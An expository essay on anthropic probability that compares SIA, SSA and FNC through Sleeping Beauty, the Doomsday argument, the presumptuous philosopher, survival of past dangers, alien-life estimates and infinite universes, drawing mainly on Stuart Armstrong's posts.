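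SIA produces this jump on waking. SSA avoids it if the reference class is always all of Beauty's awakenings, but she must then give heads a probability of 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, which Neal calls ridiculous. If the awakenings are identical, FNC gives tails a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, on waking and on learning that it is Monday, so learning which day it is can raise the probability of tails but never lower it. Armstrong's objection to FNC is sound, but no rule can meet all of these requirements.

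### Very large universes

Neal's paper, written more than twelve years before the charge, partly answers it. Neal warns against thought experiments with fantastic assumptions and doubts that two awakenings could ever be identical. A fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate and blood sugar will differ. Neal considers memory erasure only mildly fantastic, but identical experiences are arguably impossible in principle, in which case nobody stays in the top row of the table for more than a moment.

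However, a very large population can have the same effect as identical experiences. If two theories both predict so many people that someone is almost certain to have your memories, FNC gives no way to choose between them. Neal knew of this difficulty and set it aside for most of the paper by considering only smaller universes.

The essayist Brian Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, finds this unconvincing. In a big enough universe, every possible observation occurs somewhere, if only in a brain that forms by chance, so your evidence has a probability of 1 under every theory and you are left with your priors. FNC also favours such universes, because they make it most probable that someone like you exists. Tomasik suggests adding a principle of indifference, which says you are equally likely to be any of the observers you can't distinguish from yourself. If most of those who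 measure a certain physical constant live where it really has that value, you probably do too. This helps you work out where you are in a given universe, but not which universe exists.

### Medium-sized universes

As a working method, Armstrong also proposed considering only medium-sized universes, which are larger than the one we see but too small to be likely to hold a second exact copy of you. Such a universe can still be enormous. Any two people typically differ at about 20 million places in their DNA, and Armstrong put the brain's processing at 50 bits per second. At that rate, ten seconds of fully random experience would allow 2^500 different histories, or about 10^150. Even packed solid, only about 10^80 people would fit within the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light. Real experience is less random and people forget most of it, but they have far longer than ten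 seconds to diverge.

In such a universe the three rules give nearly the same answer. SIA weights each theory by the expected number of your exact copies, and FNC weights it by the chance that at least one exists. If the expected number is one in a million, the two weights differ by about one part in two million. SSA always agrees with FNC when its reference class is your exact copies, but it can still give a different answer with a wider class, such as all humans.

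FNC's inconsistency is then too small to matter. It matters again if a problem involves deliberate duplication, large numbers of simulated people or an infinite universe, and Armstrong excluded all three from the method. In June 2021 he complained that the Sleeping Beauty problem misleads people into thinking that anthropic reasoning is about complicated cases with many duplicates.

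## Applying the method to the Doomsday argument, the presumptuous philosopher and human survival

For problems without duplicates, Armstrong's advice is to reason about your own existence almost as you would about any other fact. Armstrong set out a procedure in January 2019:

1. Assume a medium-sized universe, so that you have no exact copies.
2. Check that the problem involves no deliberate duplication and no simulated people.
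3. Take a prior over the possible universes and update it on the fact that you exist.
4. Update on whatever else you know, remembering that the evidence is that you saw something, and not just that it is true.

*Practical Guide to Anthropics* advises anyone using SIA to "ignore the definition of SIA" and do a conventional Bayesian update on their own existence.

The fourth step guards against selection bias. In Neal's sailor example, a sailor has a child in one of two cities if a coin lands heads, and in both if it lands tails. If you search one city and find a child of his, the probability of tails rises to 2/3, because your search was certain to succeed on tails but had only an even chance on heads. But if someone else searches both cities and brings you one child, the probability stays at 1/2, because they would have found a child to bring you either way.

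### Surviving a danger

Suppose a coin is either fair, biased 3/4 towards heads or biased 3/4 towards tails, and you think the three equally likely. Someone tosses the coin and covers it. You eat a cake, uncover the coin and see tails. The heads-biased coin had a 1/4 chance of landing tails, the fair coin 1/2 and the tails-biased coin 3/4, so their probabilities are now 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The probability that the next toss lands tails is 7/12.

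You then learn that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have contained poison and you would have died before seeing the result. Armstrong argued that this makes no difference. If 1,200 people take part, 400 with each kind of coin, about 100 of those with heads-biased coins survive, along with 200 of those with fair coins and 300 of those with tails-biased coins. If the 600 survivors toss again, about 350 of them, or 7/12, get tails. If you know about the poison in advance, you learn exactly the same thing from surviving the cake as you would have learned from seeing the coin.

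Surviving a danger is therefore evidence that the danger was smaller than you thought. Many people have denied this about human extinction, arguing that our survival isn't evidence about the risk because we couldn't have observed our own extinction. Armstrong, who had once found this convincing, compared it to a lottery player who says that losing isn't evidence about the odds, because if they had won there would be no losing version of them to observe the loss. The argument also contradicts Bayes' rule, under which survival is neutral evidence only if it was equally probable in a safe world and a dangerous one, which would mean the two worlds were equally dangerous.

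Suppose you went into a bunker in 1956, unsure whether the Cold War was stable or unstable. The chance of nuclear war was 25 percent if it was stable and 75 percent if it was unstable. You come out in 2020 and find that there was no war. The odds of stability triple, so if you began at 50 percent, you should now be at 75 percent. The other 25 percent is the probability that the Cold War was unstable and we were lucky.

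One commenter objected that with enough inhabited planets, somebody similar to us would survive whether or not those planets were dangerous. Armstrong replied that the evidence is the survival of the actual people asking the question. Under FNC, this reply works only if those people have no exact copies elsewhere. If they do have copies, someone with their memories might be almost certain to survive in either case.

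In 2026 Armstrong added an argument about two roads through a wood. You take one, come out safely and learn that somebody had booby-trapped one of the roads. You conclude that it was the other one, just as you would if one road had been blocked or painted bright pink instead. Suppose the trap kills slowly. The version of you on the trapped road would then live long enough to know which road was trapped, and at that moment both versions should update in the ordinary way. If the other version's later death could change what you should believe, your probabilities would depend on details such as how quickly the explosion would have destroyed its brain.

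The same reasoning applies to events before you were born. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Vasily Arkhipov prevented his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. If it had fired, some people would have been alive the next day and known that a war had begun. Their counterparts in our history should therefore update normally, and so should anyone born later who shares their evidence. The argument is less persuasive for the origin of life, because nobody would exist on a lifeless Earth to update, so Armstrong has to imagine a machine recording events from orbit.

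### The Doomsday argument

About 108.5 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose the number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, with equal probability. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you are equally likely to have any birth rank, or place in the order of human births. The probability of having your rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. This shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000 toward the smaller total, raising its probability from 50 to 99.9 percent.

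Under SIA, the larger total starts with 1,000 times the weight, because it contains 1,000 times as many people you might have been. Learning your birth rank removes that advantage and leaves each total at 50 percent. Armstrong agreed with a reader that learning a low rank favours the smaller total, but replied that the update starts from near certainty that the total is large.

*Solving the Doomsday argument* treats these figures as answers to two different questions. The SIA figure, one half, is the share of all possible people with your birth rank whose universe is small. The SSA figure comes from picking one human at random in each possible universe, keeping only the universes where that human has rank 108.5 billion, and finding the share of these that are small. Armstrong imagined a time traveller who chooses people at random from all of space and time. If the traveller chooses you, that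 is bad news about the future, because any one person is more likely to be chosen from a short history than from a long one. If the traveller exists and doesn't choose you, that is very slightly good news. Armstrong concluded that the argument fails without such a traveller.

Another reader dismissed the exercise, arguing that one number can't replace a study of population growth and particular risks. Armstrong replied that the SSA version adjusts the results of such a study. If the study gave the smaller total a probability of 10 percent, SSA would raise it to about 99 percent.

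Armstrong also used a gambling game to explain why the argument is tempting. In each round you stake all your coins, with a 90 percent chance of multiplying them by ten and a 10 percent chance of losing them all. Suppose you build one coin up to 100 and then lose. Ninety of those coins were new that round, so most of the coins you ever had were lost the first time you staked them, even though the chance of losing that round was only 10 percent. Similarly, most humans might live near the end of human history even if no generation is at much risk of being the last.

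In an example from 2026, a lake is equally likely to be 200 metres, 10 kilometres or 100 kilometres across, and you row 50 metres without reaching the far side. You were certain to get this far on all three, so you have learned nothing about the width. This holds even though being in the first 1 percent of the crossing, as you would be on the two longer lakes, seems untypical.

A defender of SSA could accept this but deny that being born is like rowing. If a helicopter had dropped you at a random point on the lake and you had landed 50 metres from the starting shore, the narrow lake would be more probable. The Doomsday argument needs an equivalent of the helicopter, and Armstrong's time traveller is one candidate.

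### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA avoids the Doomsday conclusion by giving extra weight to large populations, and Bostrom's best-known objection targets this weighting. In it, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, T1 and T2, which the physical evidence supports equally. The universe contains 10²⁴ observers under T1 and 10³⁶ under T2. Before the physicists can run the experiment that would decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because T2 is already a trillion times more likely.

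In May 2021 Armstrong pointed out that this does not always follow from SIA. Suppose all the observers in the universe know their birth ranks, and the philosopher's is 24,601. Both universes have exactly one observer with that rank, so SIA gives the theories equal probability. Under SSA, the philosopher is one observer among 10²⁴ on T1 and one among 10³⁶ on T2, so T1 is a trillion times more likely. If nobody knows their rank, and T2 amounts to a trillion separate chances of producing someone exactly like the philosopher, SIA makes T2 a trillion times more likely, while SSA gives the theories equal probability.

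| | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher's rank unknown | T2 favoured by a trillion to one | Even odds |
| Philosopher's rank known | Even odds | T1 favoured by a trillion to one |

The rank must be among all observers in the universe. We know our approximate rank among humans, but not among the inhabitants of every planet. This is why SIA can be neutral about how long humanity will last and still strongly favour a universe with more planets like ours.

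Armstrong did not think the trillion-to-one odds were much of a paradox, even in cases where SIA does give them. If every possible exact copy of the philosopher guessed T2, only one in a trillion would be wrong. On this view, the philosopher has correctly answered one question, and SSA applies to a different one.

Joe Carlsmith defended the philosopher in October 2021. He thinks SIA is the better rule and accepts the philosopher's counterintuitive conclusion as a consequence. He calls it a "good bullet" to bite because accepting it leaves you with a simple theory, while rejecting it leads to endless complications. He also argues that SSA requires equally extreme confidence in cases such as the Doomsday argument, and that SSA's version is worse.

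Neither defence makes the verdict easy to act on. If the physicists ran the experiment anyway and the result favoured T1 by a million to one, the philosopher should still think T2 a million times more likely. In 2026, Armstrong responded to the problem by questioning where the even starting odds had come from.

### How much your existence says about aliens

People often take SIA to imply that the universe is full of life. In 2021 Armstrong calculated how much it changes the expected number of civilisations. Let ρ be the probability that a given planet produces an advanced civilisation, and suppose your prior for ρ has mean μ and variance σ². You exist on this planet, which had probability ρ, so you multiply the weight of each value of ρ by ρ itself. The new mean is

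μ′ = μ(1 + σ²/μ²).

The increase depends on how uncertain you were about ρ, relative to its mean. If you were sure of ρ, however small it was, your existence doesn't change your estimate. If you thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Armstrong then used published estimates for the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of stars in the galaxy and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Updating on our existence multiplied the expected number of civilisations per planet by about 7, per star by about 14 and per galaxy by about 32. The factor grows because our existence is also evidence about how many stars have planets and how many stars the galaxy contains. Armstrong also accounted for the fact that we see no other civilisations by crudely assuming a limit of one per galaxy. Under that limit, updating on our existence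 raised the expected number per galaxy from 0.027 to 0.56.

Lifeless planets usually count for more than our own existence because there are so many of them. Our existence multiplies the weight of each value of ρ by ρ, while N lifeless planets multiply it by (1 − ρ)^N. If every value starts out equally likely, our existence raises the mean from 1/2 to 2/3, and finding Mars lifeless brings it back to 1/2. After ten lifeless planets, the mean is about 15 percent, compared with 8 percent if we ignored our own existence.

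The expected number can change only slightly even when beliefs change a lot. Suppose you give equal probability to two theories, that every planet has life and that one planet in a trillion does. Your existence makes the first theory almost certain, but the expected density of life only doubles, from about a half to about one. If you had started with odds of a trillion to one against the first theory, the expected density would rise about 250 billion times.

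### Grabby aliens

The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues used anthropic reasoning to explain why we appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most of the time in which life could evolve is still to come. They proposed that "grabby" aliens spread at nearly the speed of light and stop new civilisations from arising where they have settled. If such aliens are common enough, they will soon fill the universe, so we could only have evolved before they arrived.

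Grabby aliens very close to us would already be here, so the remaining theories are that they are moderately far away or that they are very distant. Armstrong wrote in May 2021 that SIA favours neither theory over the other, while SSA favours the first. Hanson responded that we should look for another theory if the one we have makes our observations very unusual, and Armstrong took him to be applying this to SIA itself. Armstrong thought this was a category error, because SIA and SSA answer different questions, and a surprising answer is no reason to ask a different question. SSA's support for Hanson's explanation also depends on the reference class. If the class includes all the observers that grabby aliens create, we are a tiny minority whenever such aliens exist, and SSA may favour the theory that they are very distant.

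A commenter then corrected the claim that SIA is indifferent. If grabby aliens are nearer because life is more common, our own existence was also more likely, so SIA favours the theory in which they are nearer. Armstrong agreed, and explained that the two theories had not been fully defined. SIA is indifferent only if the theories differ just in how likely an existing civilisation is to become grabby, because that has no effect on whether we evolved. The commenter concluded that SIA and SSA both favour theories in which aliens are common.

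### Three priors for a trillion planets

The correction shows that much depends on how a theory connects our existence with everyone else's. This is the main point of Armstrong's 2026 post on problems without duplicates, which argues that SIA favours theories on which you were likely to exist, rather than large populations as such. The prior determines whether those theories also predict many other people. Three priors for a galaxy of a trillion planets give very different results.

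| Prior | Expected inhabited planets before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life is on every planet or on exactly one, with equal probability | Half a trillion | A trillion |
| Each planet independently has a 50% chance of life | Half a trillion | Half a trillion, plus one half |
| Life needs conditions like Earth's and is on about a million planets, or it is on a random tenth of all planets, with equal probability | About 50 billion | About 10 billion |

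With the first prior, our existence favours life everywhere by a trillion to one. Armstrong considers this prior misleading because it gives half the probability to "life is everywhere" and divides the other half among a trillion separate statements, one for each planet that could be the only one with life. With the second prior, learning that Earth has life changes only Earth's own probability, from 1/2 to 1. With the third, a planet like ours is about ten times more likely to have life on the theory with fewer inhabited planets, so our existence lowers the expected number of inhabited planets to a fifth of what it was.

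Armstrong traces the presumptuous philosopher's error to the first kind of prior, and says the effect of SIA is undefined if you know only how many observers each theory predicts. This is a good reason to doubt that even odds would be reasonable in a real case, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's thought experiment, which stipulates even odds. Armstrong doesn't recommend the second prior as it stands either, because planets are not independent. For instance, life on Earth shows that stars exist, which makes life elsewhere more likely.

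Armstrong also argues that ordinary observations should usually outweigh anthropic updates. Even an update by a factor of a trillion trillion trillion is only about 120 bits, less information than a short paragraph contains. But most of the information in a paragraph is irrelevant to cosmology, and observations can outweigh the update only if the competing theories predict different observations.

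The choice of prior can bring back the Doomsday argument. If you divide the prior probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it and then update normally, you get the SSA results. Armstrong calls such priors weird, but concedes that the arguments for ordinary updating don't exclude them.

These results all concern cases without duplication. In the same series, *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* proves that if someone may be duplicated, no rule can both match ordinary updating before and after the duplication and obey the usual laws of probability in between.

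### Infinite universes

The procedure also assumes a finite universe. A commenter on *Solving the Doomsday argument* asked what happens without that assumption, and described four infinite universes. In universe 1, almost all civilisations die out before they spread through space. In universe 2, a fair proportion of them grow to the size of a galaxy or more. Universes 3 and 4 are like 1 and 2, except that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 30 kelvin instead of 3. Some civilisations there still believe it is 3, because all their measurements have gone wrong by chance. Is there any method by which we can conclude that we are probably in universe 1 or 2, as science requires, without also concluding that we are probably in universe 1, as the Doomsday argument does?

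Armstrong first answered that people like us are numerous in universes 1 and 2 and rare in 3 and 4. The commenter replied that all four contain infinitely many, so SIA can't compare them. You could cut each universe down to a finite size, but the result depends on how you do it:

- If you keep the same volume of each, SIA favours universes 1 and 2 about equally, as we would like. But it favours even more a universe packed with computers that simulate people like us.
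- If you keep the same number of observers, SIA favours universe 1, and the Doomsday conclusion returns.
- If you keep the same number of your exact copies, SIA favours none of them.

Armstrong suggested ignoring the simulations based on what we care about, or counting only the people each observer could expect to meet within 20 million light years. The commenter thought this amounted to choosing the answer first and then adjusting the method to produce it. Armstrong conceded that "in general, the infinite case is not solved."

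By July 2021 Armstrong's advice was more confident. According to *Practical Guide to Anthropics*, infinite universes are no more of a problem for SIA than for conventional probability. This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because conventional probability also has trouble with proportions of infinite populations.

In 2026 Armstrong returned to the problem and judged it serious. If every possible observation occurs infinitely often, SIA never updates on anything. Armstrong therefore rejected the popular argument that SIA proves the universe infinite, because SIA stops working in infinite universes of this kind.

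Armstrong's replacement, distributional SIA, uses proportions instead of totals. For each world, you assign a probability to each type of observer you might be, such as the occupant of room 1 or room 2, and divide the world's prior by the sum of the squares of these probabilities. With N equally likely types, the sum is 1/N, so you multiply the prior by N, as SIA does. The rule also works for infinitely many galaxies with two rooms each, where a Sleeping Beauty occupies the first room of every galaxy on heads and both rooms on tails. Ordinary SIA can't compare the two worlds, because both contain infinitely many observers. Under the new rule, the sum is 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so tails gets twice the weight and a probability of 2/3.

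We can apply the new rule to a simplified version of the commenter's universes, in which all the civilisations in a universe are the same size and everyone in it is equally likely to have any birth rank. Larger civilisations gain weight in proportion to their size but lose it again when you learn your rank, so universes 1 and 2 end up with equal weight. Universes 3 and 4 end up with far less, because only a tiny share of their inhabitants measure 3 kelvin. The commenter wanted this result, but it depends on measuring shares by density in space and on treating birth ranks as the types. Armstrong accepts that such choices are part of the prior, and that the new rule is largely neutral on whether the universe is infinite.
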